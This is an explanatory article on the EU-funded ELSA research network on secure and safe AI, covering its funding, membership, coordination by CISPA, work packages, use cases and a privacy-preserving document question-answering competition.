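# European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA): members, coordination and governance

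## What ELSA is, who paid for it and who coordinates it

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a European research network on the security and safety of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The European Union funded it from September 2022 to August 2026. It began with 26 universities, research institutes and companies, and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinated it under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. (The European Law Students' Association uses the same acronym. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

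The EU grant has ended, a year later than first planned. A successor has taken up the work, the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems (ELSIS), which Germany's federal research ministry funds. In December 2026 CISPA had two undated job adverts for ELSIS online. *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy* describes ELSIS as "building directly on" ELSA, with Fritz again as coordinator and more than 40 partners. The postdoc must deliver a report in the project's 36th month, so ELSIS must be planned to last at least three years. The other advert, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping, Retrieval Systems & Trustworthy AI*, sets out three lines of research that closely match ELSA's. That postdoc will also look after 14 benchmarks, public test tasks on which research groups compare their methods. The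 benchmarks cover ELSA's six application areas and large language models.

### A Network of Excellence

ELSA was a Network of Excellence, a type of EU-funded project that links leading research groups. The groups stay at their own institutions but share a research plan, a name, events, and some money for travel and exchanges.

The EU has funded nine such networks in AI and robotics. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* reports spending of over €100 million on them through the research programme Horizon 2020 and its successor, Horizon Europe, and says they include more than 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations. According to a post on AIoD, a European platform for sharing AI resources, the other eight are AI4Media, dAIEDGE, ELIAS, ELISE, ENFIELD, euROBIN, HumanE AI Net and TAILOR.

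ELSA answered a European Commission call for proposals, published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*. The Commission argued that Europe has many strong research centres but "the efforts are scattered", and that groups working separately duplicate one another's work. To bring these efforts together, a network had to write a common research agenda, show progress on real datasets or use cases, run exchange programmes, and share its knowledge with outside laboratories. It could give up to a fifth of its EU money to third parties, at no more than €60,000 each. By the end of the project, its technology was to reach level 4 or 5 on a nine-step maturity scale, roughly the point at which it works in a laboratory or a realistic test setting but is not yet a product.

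The same call was for a single network on AI that is safe and secure by design, and it listed three topics the network had to cover. ELSA's applicants adopted these almost word for word as their research themes, so the European Commission set the programme's outline. The applicants added a "grand challenge" for each theme and six areas of application, including health and autonomous driving.

ELSA stated the aims of the three themes in its Strategic Research Agenda, ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023):

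- **Technical robustness and safety** is about building systems that keep working properly when somebody attacks them or feeds them distorted data.
- **Privacy** is about letting many parties train a model together on their data, with formal guarantees that the people in the data stay protected and that no participant can sabotage the result.
- **Human agency and oversight** is about making models easier for people to understand, and about the legal and ethical arrangements under which a human being can keep meaningful control of them.

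ELSA set out to do research that provides guarantees. Developers can use rules of thumb to stop known attacks, but attackers then look for new ones. ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* compares this to an arms race and gives it as the reason for foundational research. One such guarantee is a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that a model's answer will not change if the input is altered by no more than a stated amount. The proof covers all attacks within that limit, including ones not yet invented. According to the research agenda, such work must also establish what cannot be achieved, so that nobody makes false promises about it.

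### ELLIS, the network underneath

ELSA took most of its structure from the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network founded in 2018 that links machine learning researchers across Europe. Its stated purpose is to keep the highest level of AI research in Europe's open societies. ELLIS selects its members, and Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, who led one of ELSA's work packages, describes a shared standard of excellence and an internal review of research programmes, local units and individual researchers (Angelov (2026), in *ELSA*). When ELSA applied for its grant, the applicants counted over 100 organisations in the wider network and more than 337 researchers whom ELLIS had admitted as "fellows" and "scholars". Together these researchers held 113 grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists in open competition, according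 to the project's CORDIS entry.

ELSA copied three parts of ELLIS, which ELLIS calls pillars in its announcement of ELSA's launch, *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022).

ELSA had three research programmes, one for each of its themes. Each brought together people who worked on the same subject, whatever city they lived in.

Local units are organised by place. According to idw, a German science news service, an ELLIS unit may be a single legal entity or a group of universities and institutes. The units were meant to have researchers meet at their own sites as well as online. ELSA also planned fellowships to let good researchers at other institutions affiliate with a unit.

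The third part is a programme for doctoral students and postdocs. The ELLIS PhD programme pairs students with leading researchers in universities and companies and runs training and networking events. ELSA seems to have relied on this programme more than it built one of its own. Angelov describes "close collaboration" with it and reports 1,500 applicants, over a third of them in ELSA's topics.

ELISE, an earlier Network of Excellence, also grew out of ELLIS. Aalto University in Finland coordinated it until it ended in August 2024. ELIAS, which the University of Trento coordinates, plays the same role for AI and sustainability that ELSA played for security. ELLIOT, a €25 million project on large open models that handle several kinds of data, began in July 2025 and should run until June 2029. Each project has its own grant, partners and end date, while ELLIS continues. When ELSA's funding ended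 in August 2026, the ELLIS units and doctoral programme therefore carried on, and many of the same people could keep working together under other project names. This continuity may also make ELSA's end hard to notice from outside. In September 2026 ELLIS still listed ELSA among its running projects and ELISE among the concluded ones, probably because nobody had updated the page.

In the launch announcement, Bernhard Schölkopf, then president of ELLIS, argued that European AI would need transparency, accountability and trust as well as good performance. He said ELSA would tackle some of the core problems in these areas.

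### The grant and the money

Horizon Europe funded ELSA under grant agreement 101070617 (topic HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-03). The EU classed the project as a Research and Innovation Action, its standard grant for collaborative research. Work began on 1 September 2022 and was planned to last three years, to the end of August 2025. The Commission then agreed to a fourth year, as Engel (2025) reported for CISPA in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*.

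At the launch, ELLIS announced about €10 million in funding, with around €7.5 million from the EU and a further €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* gives the exact EU figure as €7,434,058.75 and the extended end date of August 2026. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, an entry in a Finnish research database, lists the same sum, rounded to the euro, with the original end year of 2025. If both are right, the extension brought no more EU money.

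According to the Finnish entry, CISPA's share was €3,430,875, or 46% of the EU grant. The next largest was the Computer Vision Center near Barcelona, with €532,291, and several partners had less than €100,000. Common costs may explain part of the gap, because a coordinator's budget often includes money that it spends on behalf of all the partners. ELSA's common spending included researchers' travel and payments of €60,000 each, the most the call allowed, to twelve start-ups and small companies. Those twelve payments come to €720,000, just under a tenth of the EU grant and well inside the limit of a fifth. How much of CISPA's share went on common costs of this kind and how much on its own research cannot be worked out from the published totals.

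Seven partners, four in Britain and three in Switzerland, received nothing from the EU grant because neither country was then associated with Horizon Europe, a status that lets organisations outside the EU receive its research money on the same terms as members. The British and Swiss governments funded them instead. The University of Birmingham had a grant of £433,595 from UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder of research (UKRI's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*). The University of Birmingham's *ELSA* describes the scheme as an "underwriting" of Horizon Europe, meaning that the British state guaranteed the money the EU would otherwise have paid. Birmingham's grant was worth about half a million euros, roughly a fifth of the combined British and Swiss contribution.

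### CISPA

CISPA is a research institute for information security, the protection of computer systems and data against attack, and it now names trustworthy AI as its second field. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, a group of large German research centres that are mainly publicly funded. Legally, it is a non-profit limited company. It has sites in Saarbrücken and nearby St. Ingbert, in the German state of Saarland, and is part of the ELLIS unit Saarbrücken.

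CISPA, a security institute, leads the AI network, which fits the Commission's request for AI researchers to work with specialists in cybersecurity and safety engineering. CISPA's field also influenced the research agenda. Security researchers begin with a threat model, a precise account of who might attack, what they can do and what they want, and only then claim that a system is secure. Under ELSA's agenda, machine learning researchers should do the same, on the grounds that "robust" or "private" has no clear meaning until someone defines the threat.

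### Mario Fritz

Fritz came to security from machine learning. He studied computer science in Erlangen, earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and was a postdoc at the International Computer Science Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, from 2008 to 2010. He then led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics until 2018, when he moved to CISPA, where he is a faculty member and leads a research group. According to CISPA, he has been an honorary professor at Saarland University since 2019. He is also an ELLIS fellow.

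His research combines information security and machine learning. In spring 2023 he and his team, with his CISPA colleague Thorsten Holz and the Saarbrücken company sequire technology, found weaknesses in large language models that let outsiders manipulate them. Partly in response, the German Federal Office for Information Security published a position paper on such models, according to Theobald (2024) in *Successful year for ELSA network*. His papers from 2026 include one on a method for keeping a chatbot's hidden instructions from users who try to extract them, a study of the ways AI agents can be attacked, and the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

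In June 2026 CISPA announced Fritz's appointment to the Scientific Panel of the EU AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can serve many purposes. The Commission chose the panel's 60 independent experts from more than 1,000 applicants, and Fritz is one of three from Germany (Michely (2026), in *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office*). Members warn the office when they think a model poses a systemic risk, advise it on how to classify and evaluate models, and help national market surveillance authorities that ask for support. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

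Members serve in a personal capacity, so Fritz does not represent ELSA or CISPA on the panel. However, CISPA's advert for the forecasting post at ELSIS lists regular exchanges with the AI Office and the panel among the tasks, so his project will be offering evidence to a body he sits on. Sahar Abdelnabi, who took her doctorate in his group, is also a member.

Fritz argued in 2022 that Europe needed such a network. He said AI could improve everyone's life, in healthcare and transport for example, but that "a blessing can quickly turn into a curse" if the technology has no secure foundation. He thought the problems were big enough that Europe's best researchers should work on them together. In January 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT came out, he said more pointedly that language models still had "enormous weaknesses" and that society should invest at least as much in the safety of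 AI as in its further development, if not significantly more. When he joined the EU panel in 2026, he spoke mostly about cyberattacks. He said AI could now find vulnerabilities on a large scale, which helps defenders, but that its offensive abilities were growing as well. He wanted the useful capabilities allowed and the dangerous ones contained.

All of these remarks come from press releases, mostly his employer's, and they make a better case for spending on AI safety than for spending on a network. Someone who agreed with all of them could still prefer to give the €7.4 million to two or three strong groups. The Commission's argument for a network is that scattered groups duplicate work and never reach critical mass. Fritz came closest to that argument in June 2025, when he welcomed the extra year as a chance for "a diverse network of excellent researchers" to continue its work and strengthen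 Europe's position in AI research.

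## Who counts as a member

ELSA had at least 44 member organisations over its lifetime. Only 15 signed the grant agreement, the contract with the European Commission that sets out the work, the funding and the spending rules. Another 11 were members from the start but did not sign. The remaining 18 joined from 2025 onwards. Their membership seems to have involved a public commitment to ELSA's aims and a contact person, but no budget. ELSA also paid EU money to 12 small companies that it did not treat as members.

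### The 26 founding members

ELSA calls the 26 organisations it started with its founding members. CORDIS divides them into one coordinator, 18 participants and seven partners. This does not quite show who signed the grant agreement, because four of the 18 participants did not. The founding members held three different legal positions:

- A **beneficiary** signs the grant agreement and receives EU money under it. ELSA had 15, including CISPA, which as coordinator also managed the grant and dealt with the Commission on behalf of the others.
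- An **affiliated entity** has a legal tie to a beneficiary. It does part of the funded work and follows the same rules as that beneficiary on which costs it may claim and how the EU checks its spending, but it does not sign the agreement. ELSA had four, all of them Italian universities tied to CINI, a consortium of Italian universities for computer science.
- An **associated partner** carries out part of the project, but does not sign the agreement and gets no EU money under it. ELSA had seven, four in Britain and three in Switzerland.

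The table combines these positions with the amounts in Research.fi. The launch announcement by ELLIS names the same 26 organisations.

| Country | Founding member | Type | Legal status | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | University of Helsinki | University | Beneficiary | €340,013 |
| France | Valeo.ai | Company | Beneficiary | €336,250 |
| France | National Institute for Research in Computer Science and Automation (Inria) | Institute | Beneficiary | €268,750 |
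| France | Yooz | Company | Beneficiary | €75,000 |
| Germany | CISPA | Institute | Beneficiary and coordinator | €3,430,875 |
| Germany | European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) | Institute | Beneficiary | €415,000 |
| Germany | Max Planck Society | Institute | Beneficiary | €231,250 |
| Italy | National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics (CINI) | University consortium | Beneficiary | €312,500 |
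| Italy | Italian Institute of Technology | Institute | Beneficiary | €231,750 |
| Italy | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | University | Beneficiary | €217,260 |
| Italy | Leonardo | Company | Beneficiary | €158,620 |
| Italy | Pluribus One | Company | Beneficiary | €81,250 |
| Italy | University of Cagliari | University | Affiliated entity | €143,750 |
| Italy | University of Genoa | University | Affiliated entity | €143,750 |
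| Italy | University of Milan | University | Affiliated entity | €143,750 |
| Italy | Polytechnic University of Turin | University | Affiliated entity | €75,000 |
| Spain | Computer Vision Center | Institute | Beneficiary | €532,291 |
| Spain | PAL Robotics | Company | Beneficiary | €87,500 |
| Sweden | KTH Royal Institute of Technology | University | Beneficiary | €209,500 |
| Switzerland | École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) | University | Associated partner | None |
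| Switzerland | ETH Zurich | University | Associated partner | None |
| Switzerland | NVIDIA | Company | Associated partner | None |
| UK | University of Oxford | University | Associated partner | None |
| UK | Lancaster University | University | Associated partner | None |
| UK | University of Birmingham | University | Associated partner | None |
| UK | The Alan Turing Institute | Institute | Associated partner | None |

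The amounts add up to the whole EU grant, to within a euro. CINI's figure excludes the money for its four universities because CORDIS reports each organisation's funding after subtracting the share of any affiliated entity. Together, CINI and the four universities received €818,750, or 11% of the grant, which put them second to CISPA and well ahead of the Computer Vision Center. Italy supplied nine of the 26 founding members and received about a fifth of the money.

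Some familiar names stand for a more specific legal entity. NVIDIA, the American chip company, took part through its subsidiary in Zurich, so it appears among the Swiss partners. Valeo Comfort and Driving Assistance, in Créteil near Paris, signed for Valeo.ai, the research laboratory of a French car-parts maker. The five companies that signed together received about a tenth of the EU grant. According to CORDIS, three of them (Pluribus One, PAL Robotics and Yooz) were small or medium-sized when they signed, although the French version of the database does not mark Yooz as such.

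### Taking part without signing

ELLIS lists ETH Zurich and Oxford as founding members, but neither signed the grant agreement, because Switzerland and the UK were not then associated with Horizon Europe. Their own governments funded them instead. Research.fi labels both universities "participants", the same word it uses for organisations that signed.

The seven associated partners seem to have been fairly well funded. Divided equally, the €2.5 million from Britain and Switzerland would come to about €357,000 each. The 18 founding members that shared the EU money with CISPA received an average of about €222,000. The comparison is rough, since ELLIS combined the pound and franc contributions into one rounded figure and NVIDIA may not have taken any public money. But Birmingham's grant, at around half a million euros, was larger than the EU share of any founding member except CISPA and the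 Computer Vision Center.

These partners also took part in ELSA's work, despite the missing signature. *First year anniversary* (Jahke, 2023) reports that all 26 founding members met at ELSA's first General Assembly, its yearly meeting, in the Italian town of Sestri Levante. Lancaster University hosted the next assembly in the English Lake District, and its researcher Plamen Angelov led the work on human agency and oversight.

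The Commission's decision to give ELSA a fourth year may have affected membership, because the Commission could extend only its own grant, not the British and Swiss ones. Oxford's project page gives the original end date of August 2025, perhaps because nobody updated it or because Oxford's funding ended then. Lancaster stayed involved, since Angelov was still presenting ELSA in April 2026 as a work package leader.

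The University of Cagliari did not sign the agreement but received EU money through its tie to CINI, a consortium that signed for several universities. Italian universities could also sign for themselves, as the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia did.

The University of Cagliari did not sign the agreement, but its professor Battista Biggio led ELSA's work on technical robustness, according to CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024). He also co-founded Pluribus One, a Cagliari cybersecurity company that did sign and had its own budget. The list of signatories therefore omits the universities of two of ELSA's three research theme leaders, Biggio and Angelov. The third, Antti Honkela, who led the work on privacy, came from the University of Helsinki, which had signed.

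### The members who joined from 2025

ELSA planned early on to add members. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official report on the project's first 18 months, describes an "ongoing expansion" in February 2024. At the General Assembly that September, members got a preview of the institutions about to join. The expansion itself began in June 2025, the month CISPA announced ELSA's fourth year. CISPA published the names of fifteen new members that September, when the grant had eleven months left.

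Engel (2025), in *15 research institutions and universities join ELSA*, lists them with their ELLIS units:

- **Austria:** Graz University of Technology (Graz), the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University (Linz) and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (Vienna)
- **Czech Republic:** Czech Technical University in Prague (Prague)
- **Germany:** Friedrich Schiller University Jena and the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry (both Jena), and the University of Freiburg (Freiburg)
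- **Netherlands:** ELLIS Unit Delft
- **Poland:** IDEAS Research Institute (Warsaw)
- **Portugal:** Instituto Superior Técnico, the Institute for Systems and Robotics, Instituto de Telecomunicações and Instituto de Engenharia de Sistemas e Computadores – Instituto de Desenvolvimento (all Lisbon)
- **Spain:** the foundation that runs ELLIS Alicante (Alicante)
- **Ukraine:** Ukrainian Catholic University (Lviv)

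Six of these eight countries had no founding member, so ELSA's reach grew from eight countries to 14. ELSA found all 15 inside ELLIS, and none is a company.

These fifteen members belong to eleven ELLIS units, because the Lisbon unit supplied four members and the Jena unit two. Delft joined as a unit, while the Lisbon institutes joined individually. The Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry is part of the Max Planck Society, which was already a founding member. ELLIS's *ELSA Expands* also announces fifteen members but names only fourteen, leaving out Delft.

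Engel writes that by joining, the fifteen committed themselves to a European vision of shaping the future of AI research and putting trustworthiness and safety first. She mentions no tasks, deadlines or staff. Leading researchers were to represent each unit and act as contact points. For Jena this was probably Joachim Denzler, the director of the ELLIS unit, because Engel lists him as the contact in *University of Jena joins renowned network of excellence*.

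The new members almost certainly got no regular share of the EU grant. The founding members' amounts already account for all of it, and the fourth year seems to have added no money. CORDIS lists none of the fifteen among the project's organisations. The new members may still have benefited from common funds, such as ELSA's mobility fund, which according to Engel paid for research trips by doctoral students, postdocs and experienced researchers. She does not say whether researchers at the new members could apply.

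Engel's announcement does not mention a vote either. ELSA seems to have intended a contact point to pass on invitations and find partners for papers, without any say over the budget. When welcoming the new members, Fritz spoke of exchanging ideas, collaborating and sharing values.

For a university that already belonged to ELLIS, joining ELSA required little and brought few binding commitments. Membership may have mattered more for future projects. CISPA says that ELSIS, ELSA's successor, has more than 40 partners, about as many as ELSA had after its expansion. If these are largely the same organisations, ELSA's last year helped to bring together the partners for ELSIS.

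### How many members there were in the end

ELSA had 26 founding members, and 15 more joined in 2025, for a total of 41. ELLIS Freiburg, however, gives a count of 47 "network partners" and 21 ELLIS units. Freiburg was one of the 15, so its count probably dates from after the expansion and includes organisations that joined later.

Three of these are known. ELSA's home page has welcome notices for Radboud University in the Netherlands, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the École Normale Supérieure in France, none of which was among the fifteen. This brings the number of identified members to 44. Another news item, headlined "And last but not least…", follows the welcome to Radboud and may announce another new member. Even if it does, at least two of the 47 remain unidentified.

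ELLIS Freiburg may also have counted differently, since "network partner" is a looser term than "member" and could include organisations that worked with ELSA without joining. The safest figures are 26 for the organisations in the EU project, 41 for the membership CISPA announced in September 2025, and about 47 for the network at its largest.

### The companies that won the industry calls

ELSA ran two competitions, called industry calls, for start-ups and small or medium-sized companies. Each winner received €60,000 of EU money and worked on a project with ELSA researchers for six months. That is more support than the universities that joined in 2025 are known to have received, but the winners did not become members. When Fritz congratulated the second group of winners, he mentioned them separately from "our network members".

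The term "third party" is confusing because the sources use it in two senses. In the Commission's call for proposals, it means an outside recipient of a small grant, such as one of these companies. CORDIS and Research.fi use it for the four Italian universities that are tied to CINI and belonged to the project from the beginning.

Lancaster University's *ELSA Industry Call* sets out the terms of the first competition, which closed on 31 May 2023. ELSA wanted the six best companies developing new AI-based applications or services. Their projects could concern methods, software or benchmarks, and did not have to fall within ELSA's six application areas. Each applicant had to find a scientific adviser in ELSA, or at least in ELLIS, who would write a letter of support and help throughout the project. The adviser could not do the project work or take payment. The company and the adviser could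 not have had previous formal links, apart from a non-disclosure agreement. These rules kept ELSA's researchers from steering the money to their own companies, but they also relied on busy professors to advise unfamiliar businesses unpaid.

Published accounts of this first competition differ on the number of winners and applications. In January 2024 Theobald reported that a panel had chosen six start-ups, and the project's official report to the Commission gives six winners from 81 applications. By July there were five winners, and CISPA's *The winners of the first ELSA Industry Call have been announced* (2024) gives "more than 200" applications. One of the six probably dropped out before the announcement. The 200 may include applications that companies began on the online platform but never finished, or that broke the rules. The figure of 81 is the better one to use because ELSA gave it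 in its formal report to its funder.

The five companies were:

- Algomo, from Britain, which makes customer-service chatbots
- OASYS NOW, from the Netherlands, which works on private ways of using health data in research
- OttCT, from North Macedonia, which searches the social media posts of cryptocurrency companies for signs of fraud
- QuantPi, from Saarbrücken, which tests AI systems for risk and performance and planned to work on malware detection
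- Sarus, from France, which lets companies analyse sensitive data without exposing it.

CISPA described the payments as EU funding. Algomo therefore received EU money through ELSA while Oxford, a founding member in the same country, received none.

CISPA wrote in July 2024 that the companies would work with ELSA "over the next six months", but they presented their finished projects at the General Assembly in September. The work must have started well before CISPA published the companies' names.

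ELSA planned to choose seven companies in its second competition (Theobald, 2024, *ELSA is funding innovative industry projects on secure and safe AI*). Money meant for the missing sixth winner may have paid for the extra place. An independent jury chose the seven, and Engel (2025) named them in April 2025 in *Winners announced*. Four work in health: Kiin AI from Britain, Starlab Neuroscience from Spain, Trace Labs from Slovenia and Vivid Mind Health from Poland. LightMirror from Lithuania and ReqCon from Belgium serve the construction industry, which was not one of ELSA's application areas. VERTLINER from Greece builds robots for use in the field.

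In June 2025, CISPA gave the total as twelve, which matches five winners from the first competition and seven from the second, in 2025. Counting the six companies first selected in 2023, instead of five, gives thirteen, one more than ELSA appears to have paid.

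## How the partners divide the work

ELSA divided its work by both method and application. Three of its six work packages developed methods, one each for robustness, privacy and human oversight. A fourth managed the six use cases, which applied these methods in fields such as health and driving. The remaining two ran the network. For example, a researcher in Helsinki might develop a privacy method in the second work package (WP2) and test it on invoices with a team near Barcelona.

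ELSA used three names for roughly the same division of work. A research programme was a theme, a grand challenge was the hard problem at its centre, and a work package was the part of the grant under which partners did and reported the work. ELLIS Freiburg also lists a fourth research programme, the ELSA Innovation Lab, which had no grand challenge. ELSA set it up to bring universities and companies together.

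### The six work packages

| Work package | Task | Leader | Other partners known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP1 | Technical robustness and safety | Battista Biggio, University of Cagliari | Oxford, Genoa, Polytechnic of Turin, CISPA |
| WP2 | Privacy and collaborative learning | Antti Honkela, University of Helsinki | Inria, EPFL, Milan, Italian Institute of Technology, CISPA |
| WP3 | Human agency and oversight | Plamen Angelov, Lancaster University | Alan Turing Institute, Birmingham, CISPA, CINI |
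| WP4 | Use cases and benchmarks | Probably Dimosthenis Karatzas, Computer Vision Center | The leads of the six use cases |
| WP5 | Probably communication, networking and the research agenda | Not published | Not published |
| WP6 | Probably management | Probably CISPA | Not published |

The evidence for the leaders varies. Lancaster University's *Lancaster Professor part of 10M Euro new European AI centre of excellence* names Angelov as leader of both WP3 and its grand challenge. CISPA describes Biggio and Honkela as leaders of the themes that WP1 and WP2 covered, and both were lead authors of the first reports from those work packages. Karatzas's role is inferred. He edited ELSA's research agenda with Fritz and the three theme leaders, and his institute had the largest share of EU funding after CISPA, which would make sense if it ran the shared benchmarks platform.

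For WP1 and WP2, the table lists the institutions whose researchers helped to write those first reports, so other partners may be missing.

In its first progress report to the Commission, ELSA described what each work package had done by February 2024. WP1 had made robustness tests more reliable and easier to run on large models, and had found ways to produce robustness certificates with less computation. Certification often fails on complex networks because exact methods take too long and faster ones give only approximate limits. WP1 had also developed methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and tested whether an attacker could distort those estimates.

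WP2 had defined its grand challenge and helped the use cases set up competitions. It had also added two themes, privacy in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and private synthetic data (artificial records that researchers can share in place of real ones). ELSA attributed the additions to developments in the wider research field. Its research agenda had listed both themes as further directions six months earlier.

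WP3 combined computer science with law and governance. Its members held workshops and interviews to find out what social and technical assumptions people make when they certify an AI system, and used the results in an analysis of how AI is governed. They also built models that explain a decision by showing prototypes, which are typical examples that resemble the case being decided. Lancaster University specialised in these models and worked with the Turing Institute and Birmingham on governance and ethics. Lancaster said its funding for WP3 and its smaller roles in other work packages was just under €500,000. Three of the five WP3 partners were British, so the British government probably paid for much of ELSA's research on oversight.

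WP4 held a workshop to agree on a common framework for the six use cases and then built the ELSA Benchmarks Platform, which opened in June 2023. Registered researchers can download a use case's data, submit their own methods and compare results. By February 2024, datasets and metrics for all six use cases had been published there.

ELSA reported on WP5 and WP6 together, without giving their titles. Together they covered communication, the competition for small companies, travel money, budget tracking and regular management meetings. The research agenda's file name includes the number D5.3, which in EU projects usually means the third deliverable of WP5. EU projects commonly put management in the last work package, so WP6 was probably CISPA's administrative work as coordinator.

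The progress report is ELSA's self-assessment. It describes most of the work as on plan and gives few figures for judging the research, so it is better evidence of who was doing what than of the quality of the work.

### The six use cases

Each use case had two leaders, a research institution and a company. All six companies among the founding members led a use case.

| Use case | Research lead | Company lead | Task | Grand challenge |
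|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | EMBL | NVIDIA | Analyse genetic and clinical data across Europe without exposing patients | Privacy |
| Autonomous driving | Max Planck Society | Valeo | Recognise roads, people and objects in unexpected conditions | Robustness |
| Robotics | KTH | PAL Robotics | Let robots learn safely from people while protecting personal data | Privacy and oversight |
| Multimedia | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | Leonardo | Detect deepfakes and manipulated media | Oversight |
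| Cybersecurity | CINI | Pluribus One | Detect new and changing malware | Robustness |
| Documents | Computer Vision Center | Yooz | Answer questions about sensitive documents | Privacy |

According to the project's official objective on CORDIS, the three grand challenges "cut across 6 use cases". But the research agenda, the source of the table's last column, places five of the use cases under one challenge each and only robotics under two, which makes seven of eighteen possible pairings. The boundaries were not strict. For example, the agenda also proposes transparency for driving systems, to be worked out together with robustness.

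Robotics shows why a use case might need more than one kind of method. A robot in someone's home could learn faster if it and other robots shared what they had learned, but its cameras record private life. The usual protection is to add random noise during training, which can make the robot less accurate and therefore less safe around people. A malicious participant might also feed the shared system false examples. The agenda concludes that simply combining existing privacy and robustness tools would not work, and that researchers would have to develop new methods that provide both.

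The method groups also took their requirements from the use cases. According to CORDIS, one of ELSA's early deliverables was a detailed analysis of all six, with specifications "to be used as input to WP1-3". The benchmarks gave the groups a way to measure broad aims such as robustness. In the driving case, a model had to handle glare, dirt and bad weather, work in an unfamiliar city, detect kinds of objects absent from its training data, and estimate its own uncertainty accurately.

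For cybersecurity, the organisers planned three tracks on malware for Android phones. Two tested detectors against programs that an attacker had deliberately altered, and the third tested them against newer malware as it appeared. By comparing the results, they hoped to learn whether detectors that resist such changes also stay accurate for longer. If so, companies could retrain them less often.

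### The documents case, from invoice to competition

The documents case began with a problem facing companies that process paperwork. They want software that can read an invoice and answer questions about it, such as who sent it and how much is due, but a single company may have too few documents to train a good model. Companies are reluctant to pool their documents because competitors could learn from an invoice who supplies whom and at what price. Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software, is the company lead.

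Federated learning partly solves this problem. Each company trains the model on its own documents and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Those changes can still reveal information about the documents, so WP2's researchers wanted to add differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the trained model would be almost the same if one company had withheld its data.

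The team first had to decide who counts as "one party". ELSA's research agenda says that protecting single documents is probably too weak, while protecting a very large supplier might leave the model unable to learn much. The team still chose to protect suppliers, which it defined to mean that an outsider should learn almost nothing from the model about whether any of a given supplier's invoices were in the training data.

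Five ELSA members then built the dataset. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (Tito, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) has fourteen authors: six from the Computer Vision Center, three from Helsinki, two each from CISPA and Yooz, and one from Inria. They collected 37,669 invoices from 6,574 suppliers and wrote 336,842 questions and answers about the invoices. These came from DocILE, an existing collection of business documents from public sources, not from Yooz's customers. Fewer than 5,000 had usable labels, so the team labelled the other 32,701 with an Amazon tool and checked the results by hand.

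They also showed that the risk was real. They trained a model without privacy protection, then removed every trace of the supplier's name from invoices and asked the model for it. The model gave the right name 3.6% of the time for suppliers in the training data, compared with 0.2% for other suppliers. Although 3.6% is low, the model could only have got those answers from memory.

Sixteen people from the same five institutions, half of them from the Computer Vision Center, then organised a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024) report the results in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*. The organisers supplied a starting model, the data and working code. Entrants in one track tried to reduce the amount of data that the companies and the server exchanged, while those in the other tried to build the most accurate model that met the privacy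 guarantee.

In the first track, a team from Carnegie Mellon University cut the traffic from about 45 gigabytes to 0.38, mainly by training only 1.4% of the model's parameters. In the second, a team from Ashoka University in India used a similar technique and beat the organisers' solution at all three required levels of privacy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers, it scored 0.62 at the weakest level, compared with 0.51 for the organisers' solution. The best model without privacy protection scored 0.89, so a company like Yooz would still lose a great deal of accuracy in exchange for the privacy guarantee.

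The research agenda had pointed out that nobody can confirm differential privacy by testing a model alone, because the guarantee covers every possible pair of datasets. The organisers therefore asked entrants in the privacy track for a mathematical proof and the source code, and several organisers checked each entry separately. Tobaben and colleagues warn that this would not work for a large competition.

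By the end of May 2024, the competition platform had 382 registrations from 21 countries but only 19 submissions, six of them in the privacy track. Few researchers know both document analysis and privacy, and the organisers said their starting solutions were hard or impossible to run on consumer hardware. They kept the benchmark open on ELSA's platform and planned a follow-up for 2025 in which teams would attack the trained models.

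The case worked much as ELSA's plan intended. The problem came from a company's field, WP2 supplied the privacy methods, and WP4's platform kept the result available to outsiders. The winners and runners-up came from the United States, India and Japan and had no connection to the organisers, so the benchmark also brought in ideas from well outside ELSA.

### The Strategic Research Agenda

ELSA wrote its research agenda by merging work from the three method groups. Each group first produced a report on its own grand challenge:

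- **WP1's report** had four lead authors, all from Cagliari: Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu, Maura Pintor and Biggio. Six others contributed, including Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford and Tatiana Tommasi of the Polytechnic of Turin.
- **WP2's report** had one lead author, Honkela. Among his nine contributors were Martin Jaggi of EPFL, Catuscia Palamidessi of Inria and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of Milan.
- **WP3's report** had five lead authors: Angelov and Dmitry Kangin of Lancaster, Umang Bhatt, and the governance researchers Karen Yeung and Rotem Medzini of Birmingham. There were seven contributors.

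Altogether, 29 people worked on the three reports, and Fritz contributed to all of them. He, Angelov, Biggio, Honkela and Karatzas then edited the material into one 52-page document. It lists twelve contributors, including the five editors, from six institutions. ELSA published it as version 1.0 on 31 August 2023, at the end of the project's first year.

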